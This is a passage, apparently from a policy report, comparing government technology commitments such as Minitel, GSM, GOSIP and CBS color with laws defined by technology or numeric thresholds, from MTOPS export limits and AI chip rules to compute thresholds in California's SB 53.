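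The decision to launch Minitel was hardly premature. In 1982 no other technology could have given ordinary households the same services, and the OECD considered Minitel the most advanced system of its kind until web browsers appeared in the early 1990s. If the government had waited for the web, the public would have gone without online services for about a decade. The decision to back Transpac is more debatable, because French officials knew about Cyclades. But Cyclades was a research network, and nobody had shown that it could support a paid service for millions of people.

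Minitel was a sensible choice at first, but France Télécom and public bodies were too slow to leave it. By 1991, Sutherland was describing its future as uncertain because technology was changing faster and customers resisted paying the full price of information. Yet France Télécom was still promoting faster connections and improved terminals in 1994 and 1995, while public bodies blocked free websites.

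After that, keeping the old network open did little harm, since anyone who preferred the web could use it. *Minitel Reached 25 Million People* reports 10 million connections a month in February 2009 and 810,000 terminals still running when the network closed. Minitel had remained popular for banking, partly because some terminals could read bank cards securely.

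## Comparing cases, including early commitments that worked

HD-MAC, the Fifth Generation project and Minitel became famous partly because other technologies overtook them, so they can't show how often early commitments fail. Researchers call this problem selecting on the outcome. Suppose governments back 1,000 technologies early and historians write about the 50 most spectacular failures. Somebody who reads only those histories sees a failure rate of 100 percent, but the real rate might be 5 percent if those were the only failures, or 60 percent if most failures were too dull to write about.

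Studying only failures also makes it easy to misjudge their causes. Officials in all three famous cases hoped to beat a foreign industry, but national pride explains little about what went wrong if the officials behind successful commitments felt it too.

The three cases are also a tiny sample. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) describes a dataset of about 18,000 measures that governments took between 2010 and 2022 to steer what their economies produce. Most of these don't bet on a particular technology, and the dataset counts a grant to one company the same as a national plan. HD-MAC was one of 816 projects in the Eureka research program, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europeans Still Grapple With Technology Policy* (1993). Four more cases, two of which produced technologies that lasted, make the comparison fairer.

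### The GSM mobile standard

In the 1980s European countries had several incompatible analog mobile networks, so a phone from one country often did not work in another. In June 1987 the Council of the European Communities adopted a directive, available on EUR-Lex, that reserved two frequency bands for a single digital system, GSM. In the preamble, the Council called it "realistic" to expect GSM to occupy both bands exclusively within ten years of January 1991.

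GSM lets eight phones share a channel by giving each a time slot of less than a thousandth of a second. Its main rival was CDMA, which the American company Qualcomm promoted from the end of the 1980s. With CDMA, many phones transmit on the same frequencies at once, and the receiver uses a code to pick out each signal. CDMA later became the basis of third-generation networks, but nobody had a commercial version in 1987. GSM networks began opening in 1991, and it became the most widely used mobile standard in the world.

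European law imposed GSM, like HD-MAC, as a single standard, partly to help European manufacturers. But engineers had compared rival GSM prototypes in 1986, before the Council acted. Customers also had little to give up, because few owned a mobile phone, whereas nearly every household already had a working television.

Even so, the law eventually became outdated. Third-generation networks, called UMTS in Europe, opened around 2003 but could not use the GSM bands. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) was meant to change this, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) opened the bands to UMTS and other systems. Although GSM had been a good choice, the law had reserved the bands for it about six years too long.

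### GOSIP and TCP/IP

Computers on a network need shared protocols, or rules for exchanging data. In the 1980s, the two main families of protocols were incompatible. International standards bodies were developing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), and the US military had funded TCP/IP, which the Internet uses.

The US government chose OSI for its own purchases. According to *History of Computer Communications*, representatives of 19 government organizations worked from September 1986 on a common specification, the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP). *GOSIP Overview* records that the standard became official in February 1989, and that from August 1990 agencies had to specify it whenever they bought new networking products or made major upgrades.

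The aim was sensible, because agencies wanted equipment from different manufacturers to work together. But TCP/IP products could already do this, and many agencies were using them. GOSIP also regulated what agencies bought, so they could buy OSI software without using it. In 1994 Tech Monitor reported observers' claims that most of the OSI technology bought under the rule "was simply left in its wrapping". Scott Bradner's 1994 column *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* compared GOSIP's official status to that of an official Olympic toothpaste.

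A federal panel reviewed the policy and concluded that no single family of protocols met all the government's needs. Its members came from agencies with experience running networks, such as the Defense Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) then removed the requirement and allowed agencies to choose Internet standards or OSI.

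NIST noted when it announced the panel that the government had helped develop both protocol families. The government had therefore funded TCP/IP, which prevailed, even while it required agencies to buy OSI products. This worked as a hedge, though nobody seems to have planned it as one. Leaving GOSIP cost little because the government only had to change a purchasing rule, and most agencies had no OSI network to replace.

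### CBS color television

In the late 1940s the broadcaster CBS developed a color television system in which a disc with red, blue and green segments spun in front of the tube. Its rival RCA was working on an electronic system. Dishman (2013) reports in *The Following Program* that the FCC rejected both in 1947, when RCA expected to need another four or five years. After field tests in 1949 and 1950, the FCC decided that CBS had the best color picture and that RCA's receiving equipment was "exceedingly complex".

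CBS's color signal was incompatible with the seven to nine million televisions that Americans already owned. Those sets needed a $15 to $50 adapter to show a CBS color broadcast even in black and white, and a $60 to $150 converter to show it in color.

The FCC knew this and worried that waiting would make it worse, since Americans were buying five or six million more sets each year. According to the Early Television Museum, the FCC offered to allow time for somebody to develop a compatible color system if manufacturers built new sets that could handle both signals. It calculated that within a year 40 percent of sets in use would be able to receive CBS's broadcasts. Manufacturers refused, and on October 11, 1950, the FCC adopted the CBS system. The FCC's worry about waiting is Collingridge's argument for acting early, and in this case it led to a mistake.

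RCA sued. Three federal judges in Chicago doubted that the FCC should have refused to hear more evidence when industry scientists might soon solve the compatibility problem, and they mentioned an estimate that conversion would cost the public more than a billion dollars. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the FCC in May 1951, and CBS began regular color broadcasts in New York on June 25. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Color Television* reports that CBS found few viewers with color sets and stopped the broadcasts on October 19. The same month, the government banned the manufacture of color televisions because of the Korean War.

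An industry committee, the NTSC, used the pause to finish a compatible system based on RCA's, and the FCC adopted it in December 1953. Television Digest (1953) reported that the commissioners expected very expensive receivers and more interference than with black and white. They approved the system anyway because the industry supported it, existing sets could show its broadcasts in black and white, and companies could keep improving their equipment without making viewers' sets useless. The decision, printed in Broadcasting Telecasting (1953), also deleted the CBS rules, and the new standard lasted for more than half a century.

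The FCC was fortunate that the war stopped production. Otherwise, CBS might have had two years to build an audience, and by 1953 many households might have owned sets that worked only with its system.

### Light-water nuclear reactors

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the 1950s this was one of several promising designs. Britain and France built reactors cooled by gas, and Canada developed one that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

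Robin Cowan's 1990 study traced the success of light water reactors to the US Navy, which wanted compact reactors for submarines. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it adapted the naval technology, and the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania opened in 1957. American subsidies and low introductory prices helped light water spread at home and in Europe. By the time other designs were ready to compete, manufacturers had much more experience with light water. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* accepts this account, adding that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate and that the reasons for choosing light water were largely non-technical.

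This is the best example of lock-in among the seven cases, but the choice may not have been a bad one. Nobody knows how good the other designs would have become with the same investment. Britain stayed with gas-cooled reactors for decades, and its second generation of them had long delays and large cost overruns, so gas cooling was not an obvious missed opportunity.

### The seven cases together

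The table shows the time from the first clear warning, such as a working rival or an unfavorable expert review, to the end of the commitment. The start and end dates are judgments, and another historian might shift some of them by several years.

| Case | Form of commitment | Who kept rivals going | Who had to use it | Years from clear warning to exit | Who resisted exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
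| HD-MAC | Required standard and research money | American companies, broadcasters using PAL | Some broadcasters and manufacturers | 2 for the policy, 4 for the law | Companies and officials who pointed to past investment |
| Fifth Generation | Research money | Computer makers worldwide | Nobody | Up to 3 | Researchers in the same field |
| Minitel | State-run service | Mainly American researchers and companies | Nobody | About 17 | France Télécom and service providers |
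| GSM | Reserved frequencies | American companies | Operators in the reserved bands | About 6 | Not clear |
| GOSIP | Purchasing rule | The US government itself | Federal agencies, on paper | Up to 5 | Hardly anyone |
| CBS color | Required standard | RCA and other manufacturers | Color broadcasters | 3 | Hardly anyone by 1953 |
| Light-water reactors | Military development and subsidies | Britain, Canada and others | Nobody | No exit | Does not apply |

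The clearest pattern is that these technologies did worse when people already had equipment that worked. HD-MAC, CBS color and GOSIP all required people to replace or supplement working equipment, and all three failed. GSM and Minitel offered most customers something new, and both spread quickly.

Making a technology compulsory mattered less than one might expect. Governments did so in one great success, GSM, and in three failures. When people disliked a required technology, they usually found a way around it. Agencies left OSI software unused, and European broadcasters moved to satellites that the 1986 directive didn't cover.

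Governments dropped a technology quickly when few people used it and slowly when somebody was earning money from it. Crépin-Leblond recalls that France Télécom's leaders laughed at his presentation on the Internet in 1997, when Minitel was still bringing in hundreds of millions a year. How quickly a government dropped a technology is therefore a poor measure of how well it behaved. The FCC could drop CBS color after little more than three years mainly because hardly anybody owned a set, and correcting the mistake would have taken longer if more people had.

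Rival technologies survived in all seven cases, often because another country or company was paying for them. Their survival probably made it easier to leave the technology a government had backed, but testing this would require a case in which every rival disappeared.

Seven cases are too few to establish any of these patterns. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each commitment had some feature, so that the feature had no connection to success. The chance that it would perfectly separate the successes from the failures in seven cases is 1 in 64. But a historian who considers 20 such features has about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one that does. The cases are also famous ones, not a random sample.

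### Studies of larger groups of programs

Cohen, Noll and colleagues (1991), in *The Technology Pork Barrel*, studied six American programs: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. They wrote a detailed history of each and examined why officials continued, changed or ended it. In a newspaper interview with Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, Cohen agreed that only the satellites had been worth their cost, though she considered solar cells a technical success.

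Cohen called the other four programs failures because officials did not restructure them after learning that they probably wouldn't work. She did not fault them for losing money, since she thought it was reasonable for a government to pay to find out whether something works.

The breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, is her main example. In the 1960s it seemed necessary because electricity use was growing fast, uranium looked scarce and the light-water industry was booming. By 1975 none of this was true, yet the government spent another eight years trying to build a demonstration plant at Clinch River, Tennessee. As the plant's estimated cost grew, officials cut the smaller research projects that might have been useful later. The plant had subcontractors all over the country, which made it popular in Congress.

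Synthetic fuels were a poor choice. Regulation's *New Technology Policy* quotes Cohen and Noll's judgment that the program had "a quality of madness to it" and goals that were "unattainable from the start". Its publisher, the Cato Institute, is a think tank that opposes such programs. Cohen also told Michaud that the country had probably moved too fast into light-water nuclear power.

The book's main weakness as evidence is that it covers only six large, politically prominent programs. Cohen's definition of failure also makes slow cancellation look more important, because a program that officials canceled promptly would not count as a failure, however foolish it was.

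The National Academies' 1992 report *Government Support for Civilian Technology* describes government support that worked in farming, computers, aircraft and medicine. Government or military users supported every major American computer project between 1945 and 1955, and federal purchases later kept the supercomputer maker Cray in business at critical moments. The report's committee wanted a larger federal role, so its choice of examples may be as one-sided as a list of famous failures. But these programs generally supported many projects at once, which may help explain why they did well.

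A 1993 evaluation of Eureka covered a broader range of projects. Independent experts investigated 417 projects and collected questionnaires from 1,170 industrial participants. According to The Christian Science Monitor, about 40 percent of the companies had developed a new or improved product or process, while 18 percent would have done their project without public money. In a few cases, the funding led companies to continue fruitless work they would otherwise have abandoned. These results are only moderately reliable, because subsidy recipients were judging their own projects and only 11 percent of the projects were complete.

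### What recent economic research adds

Older statistical studies often found that industries with more government support performed worse. Juhász and colleagues explain why this proves little. In their model, an industry's performance is

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

Here A is what the industry could achieve, θ is the size of the market problem holding it back, s is the subsidy, and φα(s) is the cost of the subsidy, which rises faster as the subsidy grows. If A is 10 and the cost is 5s², an industry with a θ of 0.2 has a best subsidy of 0.2, which raises its performance from 8 to 8.2. With a θ of 0.6, the best subsidy is 0.6, which raises performance from 4 to 5.8. The industry with the larger subsidy performs worse, even though both subsidies helped and the government chose the best amount for each. A government that gave money to its friends could produce the same negative correlation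 between subsidies and performance.

Newer studies look for events that changed government support for reasons unrelated to an industry's prospects. In two such cases, the governments seem to have chosen reasonably well. South Korea promoted heavy industry and chemicals in the 1970s because its leaders feared for national security, and the targeted industries increased their output and productivity. The enormous American research effort in the Second World War affected where innovation happened for decades, though the whole long-run effect came from the 5 percent of places that had been most innovative in 1930.

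However, these studies usually compare places or industries, so they can't show how the whole economy would have done without the program. Governments may also choose differently in wartime. And promoting the chemical industry is a different task from choosing between two television standards, so the results are only indirectly relevant to HD-MAC.

Other reviews are more cautious. *Are industrial policy instruments effective*, published by the OECD, finds good evidence for well-designed general incentives but only limited and inconclusive evidence for targeted support. The IMF's *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively* (2026) suggests that broader reforms often bring larger benefits. Economists also disagree about which countries use industrial policy most. Juhász and colleagues count policy measures and find far more in rich countries. The World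 Bank's *Industrial Policy for Development* (2026) finds that developing economies use them more intensively, with business subsidies in upper-middle-income countries at a record 4.2 percent of GDP.

### Bad choices or slow exits?

For research money and subsidies, slow exit is the better explanation. Juhász and colleagues argue that a government doesn't need to pick winners consistently if it can "let losers go." Suppose it puts $10 million into each of ten projects and two of them return $80 million each. If it then stops funding the other eight, it has spent $100 million and received $160 million. If it first spends another $10 million on each of the eight, it has spent $180 million and lost $20 million, even though it chose the same projects.

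The US Department of Energy's loan programs supported both Tesla and the solar company Solyndra. The loss on Solyndra was acceptable because the programs also helped Tesla survive, but the government kept supporting Solyndra long after the company had clearly become unviable.

Compulsory standards are different because a government cannot require several competing ones and later drop those that fail. The FCC in 1950 and European ministers in 1992 both imposed a standard when they had reason to think a better one was close. Both changed course within a few years, so their main mistake was the original choice of standard. GOSIP is a milder example of this mistake, since many experts in the late 1980s still expected OSI to win. GSM was a good choice, but the law setting its frequency rules was slow to change.

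Governments can also withdraw support too soon. Slides by Tristan Reed of the World Bank, published by Development Asia (2026), suggest that the real difficulty may be "keeping winners long enough". Reed notes that China's solar subsidies encouraged patents over 20 years, while the United States reversed its green industrial policies after three. Cohen had earlier noted that American alternative energy research lost its funding when the price of oil fell.

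Fear of sudden cuts can make bad programs harder to stop. Cohen observed that scientists with small projects don't expect them to last, so they try to make them big enough to be hard to cancel. Juhász and colleagues recommend clear benchmarks, close monitoring and an agreed way to reverse course. Benchmarks set at the start can also protect a promising program from a change in political fashion.

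## How older laws that named a technology or a number have aged

Several older laws used a performance figure or a description of a device to define what they covered, so they resemble a compute threshold more closely than HD-MAC or Minitel do. The most similar is an American limit on computer exports, which was also expressed in arithmetic operations.

### How officials rated a computer

From the early 1990s, American companies needed a government license to sell computers above a certain speed to many countries, because fast computers can help people design weapons and break codes. The Commerce Department expressed speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. It calculated this figure from a machine's specifications and did not time the machine on real work. As GAO's *Export Controls* explained in 1998, a higher rating meant greater raw speed but not necessarily better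 performance on a given program. (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, is the audit agency of Congress.)

The formula gave each operation a weight that depended on the length of the numbers involved:

weight = 1/3 + (length in bits) / 96

The formula counted a calculation with 64-bit numbers as 1 and one with 16-bit numbers as one-half. A chip that could perform either one 64-bit calculation or four 16-bit calculations at each step scored 1 on long numbers and 4 × 1/2 = 2 on short ones, and the formula used the higher score. In the 1990s, manufacturers of cheap consumer chips added fast short-number arithmetic for sound and video, but scientific simulations mostly need long numbers. According to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), by the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the formula could overstate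 the scientific ability of machines with such chips by a factor of two.

Adding processors raised a computer's rating almost in proportion. GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) lists manufacturers' estimates of 1,283 MTOPS for one Pentium III Xeon chip and about 1,100 more for each additional chip, so a server with eight reached 8,983.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) traces the limit back to 1992. In 1996 the Commerce Department divided countries into four groups, and most of the later argument was about the third group, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the general limit before 1996 and, from then on, the limit for civilian buyers in the third group.

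| Date of change | Limit (MTOPS) | A machine near the limit, with its rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | A supercomputer of the period |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Somewhat faster than the Cray used to design the F-22 fighter (958) |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | By late 1999, a server with eight Pentium III Xeon chips (8,983) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | A server with eight faster Xeon chips, expected in mid-2000 (12,251) |
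| February 2000 | 20,000 | Slightly slower than a four-chip server expected that fall (24,000) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | An eight-chip server expected in early 2001 (26,000) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | A server with 32 Intel Itanium chips (about 190,000) |
| April 2006 | 0.75 in a new unit | A specialized supercomputer |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that the performance limit for exporting computers without a license had been revised seven times since 1993 and had risen nearly a thousandfold in eight years, doubling about every ten months on average. It had to rise that fast to stay above ordinary products. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have required a license under the 1996 limit.

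### A slow rule, then a hasty one

In November 1997 Congress made the figure harder to change. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the third group. If a reviewing agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. To raise the notification figure, the president had to send Congress a written justification and then wait six months.

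The six-month waiting period was long for the computer industry. In July 1999 President Clinton announced that the figure would rise to 6,500 early the next year. By October, single chips from Motorola (2,469) and AMD (2,130) already exceeded the figure still in force. He announced another increase in February 2000, which took effect on August 14. Sixteen days after that, he had to announce yet another. Congress then cut the waiting period to 60 days.

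The notification rule covered far too many computers. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for export to the third group, and only 141 (3.4 percent) required a license. Officials also forgot to update some of the figures. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that a 500 MTOPS figure in a section on how long license decisions take had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limit rose.

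In 2002 officials made the opposite mistake. They raised the limit to 190,000 because an industry coalition told them servers with 32 Itanium chips would soon flood the market. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the president's report and found that only one was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or customers for it. GAO called the increase premature. The United States had also acted without the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls by consensus. Their limit was still 28,000.

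The law required the president to consider what foreign armed forces could do with faster computers, but officials mostly considered what companies were about to sell. The August 2000 limit of 28,000 MTOPS was slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS of a server due the following year. The report justifying the limit covered only 22 of 172 known military uses, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). By 2002, computers at or below the new limit could handle 98 percent of the US Defense Department's military computing. Officials reasonably argued that a license requirement achieves little if a buyer can easily get the same machine elsewhere. But setting the limit by what was on sale meant that it no longer marked the point at which a computer became dangerous.

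### Clusters and the replacement of MTOPS

Raising the limit also could not address clusters, in which many ordinary computers are connected to work on one task. By 1999 engineers had built clusters rated at up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anybody could buy, and connecting the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. Because the export rules covered individual machines, a buyer needed no license to assemble a cluster rated at two and a half times the limit set in 2000. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was "outdated and invalid".

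Clusters could not fully replace supercomputers because they were difficult to run and some problems cannot be divided into parts for separate machines to solve at the same time. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not provide comparable capabilities. The limit therefore still kept some useful computing capability from foreign weapons laboratories, though less than intended.

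A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls, but the government used it for another eleven years, partly because nobody had a good replacement. Some experts suggested tying the limit to the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers so that it would rise automatically, but that would not have stopped anyone from building a cluster either.

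The 1997 statute was another obstacle. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls but had to keep them because the statute required it. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the measure by regulation in April 2006, after the president had sent Congress a report.

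The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts how many trillion calculations a computer can perform per second using numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies that count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. At a peak speed of 2 trillion of these calculations per second, a vector machine scores 1.8, which exceeds the limit of 0.75, while an ordinary machine scores 0.6.

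This removed the distortion from short numbers and directed the controls at specialized machines that few companies made. It also largely gave up on controlling clusters. The Bureau chose 0.75 partly because Chinese engineers had already built clusters that powerful. The weights were only a "rough approximation" of how the two kinds of machine compared at the time, so the new unit relied on an assumption about computer design that could become outdated too. The limit did become outdated, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it again after another report to Congress.

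### The chip rules since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* applied a similar method to AI chips. A chip needed a license for export to China if it exceeded both a performance score of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second. The performance score is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips.

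Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. The A800 computes as fast as the A100 but exchanges data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second, so it needed no license. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, reports that the Bureau thought such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect limit a year later. A data center chip now needed a regular license if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip that scores 4,000 and measures 600 square millimeters has a density of 6.7 and needs a regular license. If it measures 800, its density is 5 and it qualifies for a lighter procedure. Export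 Compliance Daily reported that officials wanted to stop companies from buying larger numbers of smaller chips that would be equally powerful together. The density test let them do this without restricting old, inefficient chips.

Nvidia designed around this version as well. The lighter procedure began at a score of 2,400 for most data center chips, and Nvidia's H20 scored 2,368. The H20 had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's leading chip, the H100, but its memory was faster, which made it useful for running trained models. In April 2025 the government required licenses for the H20 anyway, and began granting them that summer.

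In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell much faster chips to China. Companies still need a license, but officials now consider each application on its merits, rather than presuming they will refuse it, if the chip's performance score is below 21,000 and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said in a press release that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But he also argued that sales of the H200 would strengthen the American industry, so the higher figure reflects a change of policy toward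 China as well as the aging of the old number.

The latest revision took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in other countries over the Internet, a gap that CSET pointed out in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from evading the restrictions through "remote computing arrangements". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says exporters need a license if they know that a data center will provide companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, with computing power above a combined score of 12 million, or roughly 760 H200 chips. Linked data centers count as one, so the rule covers the combined computing power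 that the MTOPS limit missed.

The Bureau can revise these rules without consulting the public first, and both 2026 revisions took effect on the day it published them. This also makes the rules unstable. A worldwide licensing system it issued in January 2025 was never enforced, and the November rule repealed most of it.

### Utah's digital signatures

A law can become outdated without containing a number. In 1995 Utah passed the Digital Signature Act, the first American law of its kind. It relied on public-key cryptography, in which each person has two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The signer uses the private key to calculate a code from the document, and anyone with the public key can check that the code is genuine and that nobody has changed the document. A company called a certification authority issues a certificate confirming who owns the public key. Under Utah's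 law, a signature made this way had the same legal effect as one on paper if a state-licensed authority had issued the certificate.

The technology was sound, and web browsers still use public-key certificates to check that a website is genuine. But Utah's legislators expected ordinary people to obtain certificates and sign contracts with them, and hardly anyone did. The law discouraged people from using certificates, because someone who was careless with a private key could be responsible for documents that a thief signed with it. Most people preferred to type their names or click a button.

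Lawmakers soon wrote signature laws that did not depend on a particular technology. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for states published in 1999, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 accept any "electronic sound, symbol, or process" that a person adopts intending to sign. These laws cover a signature drawn with a finger on a phone, which few people had in mind at the time. E-SIGN also limits states' freedom to favor one technology. Utah adopted the model law in 2000 and repealed its earlier digital signature act in 2006.

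Utah's mistake did little damage because its law offered an additional way to sign and did not invalidate others. The neutral laws have a drawback too, since they leave courts to decide whether a particular person clicked the button. The European Union combined a neutral rule with something closer to Utah's idea. It accepts all kinds of electronic signatures as evidence, but automatically treats only those made with approved certificates and devices as equivalent to handwritten ones.

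### The Audio Home Recording Act and the MP3 player

In the late 1980s, record companies feared digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of music at home. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Manufacturers of digital audio recorders had to build in a system that stopped people from copying copies, and they had to pay royalties of 2 percent on recorders and 3 percent on blank media. In return, consumers could copy music for private use without being sued.

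The computer industry did not want these duties, so Congress defined the devices narrowly. The law covered a recorder only if its recording function was designed or marketed mainly for copying music. The source it copied from had to contain only sounds and material incidental to them, which ruled out a disk that also held computer programs.

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia introduced the Rio, a pocket MP3 player that stored about an hour of music. Record companies sued because it had no copy-control system and Diamond had paid no royalties. A federal appeals court ruled against them in June 1999 because the Rio did not fit the law's definition. It received its music from a computer's hard drive, which contains programs as well as sounds. The record companies complained that anybody could escape the law by copying music through a computer. The court replied that Congress seemed to have created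 that loophole deliberately.

The definition was reasonable while people copied music with tape recorders, but it excluded the machine most people soon used. In 2020 another appeals court used similar reasoning to exclude car stereos that copied CDs onto a built-in hard drive. The act is still in force but applies to few products people buy. People disagree about whether this was a failure, because record companies lost the protection they had negotiated but consumers got a decade of portable players without mandatory copy controls.

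### Two broadly worded laws

The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 supports the idea that lawmakers might do better with broad definitions if narrow ones become outdated. Congress passed it after a newspaper published a list of videos that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. The act covers companies that rent, sell or deliver "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials", and restricts what they may reveal about their customers.

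Hulu, a streaming company, argued in 2012 that "materials" in the law meant physical objects. A federal judge in California disagreed and read the law as covering video content however a company delivers it. The law therefore still applies now that cassettes have fallen out of use. Its drafters named the technology they knew, added "similar", and tied both to a concern that did not change, the privacy of what people watch.

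Parts of the law became outdated despite its broad wording. The rules on customers' consent suited a video store, and Congress had to amend them around the end of 2012 so that people could agree online in advance. The broad wording has also made the law unpredictable. People have sued news sites and sports leagues for sending viewing data to Facebook through hidden tracking code, with damages of $2,500 a person at stake. In 2024 and 2025, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether someone who only subscribes to such a company's newsletter is one of the "consumers" the law protects.

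The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows a greater danger. Its 1984 definition of a computer covers nearly any "high speed data processing device" except typewriters, pocket calculators and similar devices. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2010 that this includes almost everything with a microchip. In 2011, a federal appeals court applied the definition to a basic cell phone that its owner had used only for calls and text messages.

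This mattered little at first, because the 1984 law punished only a few kinds of conduct, mostly involving government or financial records. Congress later extended it to any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers practically any computer on the Internet. Prosecutors could then argue that employees committed a federal crime by using a work computer for a forbidden purpose.

In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court ruled that this was not a crime under the act, partly because the government's reading would have covered a vast amount of ordinary behavior. The ruling narrowed the conduct the law prohibits but did not change its definition of a computer. A broad definition of what a law covers is therefore more tolerable when the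 duties attached to it are narrow, but it can become harmful if a legislature later adds duties.

### Three causes of failure

The narrow rules failed for three different reasons, which need different repairs.

A number written into law can become outdated, as the MTOPS limits of the late 1990s did when ordinary products caught up with figures chosen for supercomputers. The fix is to set a new number, and the main difficulty is timing the change.

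When a unit stops measuring what matters, no limit set in that unit works. A limit of 70,000 MTOPS would have matched what clusters could do, but it would also have freed from control most of the specialized machines that officials wanted to restrict. A limit low enough to cover the parts of a cluster would have covered ordinary desktop computers. The Audio Home Recording Act had a similar problem, because once people copied music with computers, a device's main purpose no longer reliably indicated whether it could copy music. Replacing a unit takes longer than changing a number because people have to agree on the replacement. Officials raised the MTOPS limit twice in 2000 alone, but they didn't abandon MTOPS until eleven years after the 1995 study.

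Companies can also design products to stay just outside a rule, as Nvidia did. How much this undermines the rule depends on what the product gives up. Nvidia's A800 chip lost interconnect speed but kept nearly all its value for training, so the 2022 rule had little effect. The H20 chip lost most of its arithmetic speed, so the 2023 rule made it worse for training, although not for running models. When a rule's limit closely tracks the dangerous ability, a company that stays below it has to sell a less dangerous product, which is partly what the government wanted.

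These laws show that each kind of failure happens and roughly how long it takes to repair, but not how common it is. All of them are American, and they are well known because auditors, judges or critics wrote about them. A definition that fits well for 30 years produces few lawsuits and no critical reports, so failures are probably overrepresented among these examples. Only the export controls set thresholds based on arithmetic operations, so they are the best guide to AI training thresholds, but one agency wrote both sets of rules and the chip rules are only four years old. Export controls also give foreign buyers a strong reason to look for substitutes, because they can't get the product without a license. An AI developer that crosses a threshold usually has to do more paperwork and testing, and may decide that avoiding the threshold isn't worth the effort.

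## What current AI laws say they cover

Nearly all AI laws use a training compute figure to define what they cover. The American laws and bills use the same one, 10^26 operations, which first appeared in a presidential order as a temporary measure. The laws' definitions mostly avoid defining a model as a transformer or describing how today's language models work. Either could make the laws outdated, as happened with the Audio Home Recording Act.

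### Searching for today's technology

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) does not contain the words "transformer", "large language model", "token" or "self-supervision". The closest match is a phrase about how inputs are "transformed into outputs". "Parameter" appears twice, once in the definition of a model weight and once in a passage about a planned public computing cluster.

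SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The definition doesn't require a particular network design, such as a transformer, so a language model with a completely new design could meet it.

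The foundation model test could still exclude an important system if that system learned entirely by acting in simulated worlds, since its developer could argue that it had not trained on a "broad data set." This is a remote possibility for now, because leading models still begin with pretraining on text.

SB 53's definition of a model weight has a narrower effect. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights, and developers must report any theft of weights that leads to death or injury. If future models stored what they had learned in some other form, these provisions would no longer work as intended, but the law would still cover the models.

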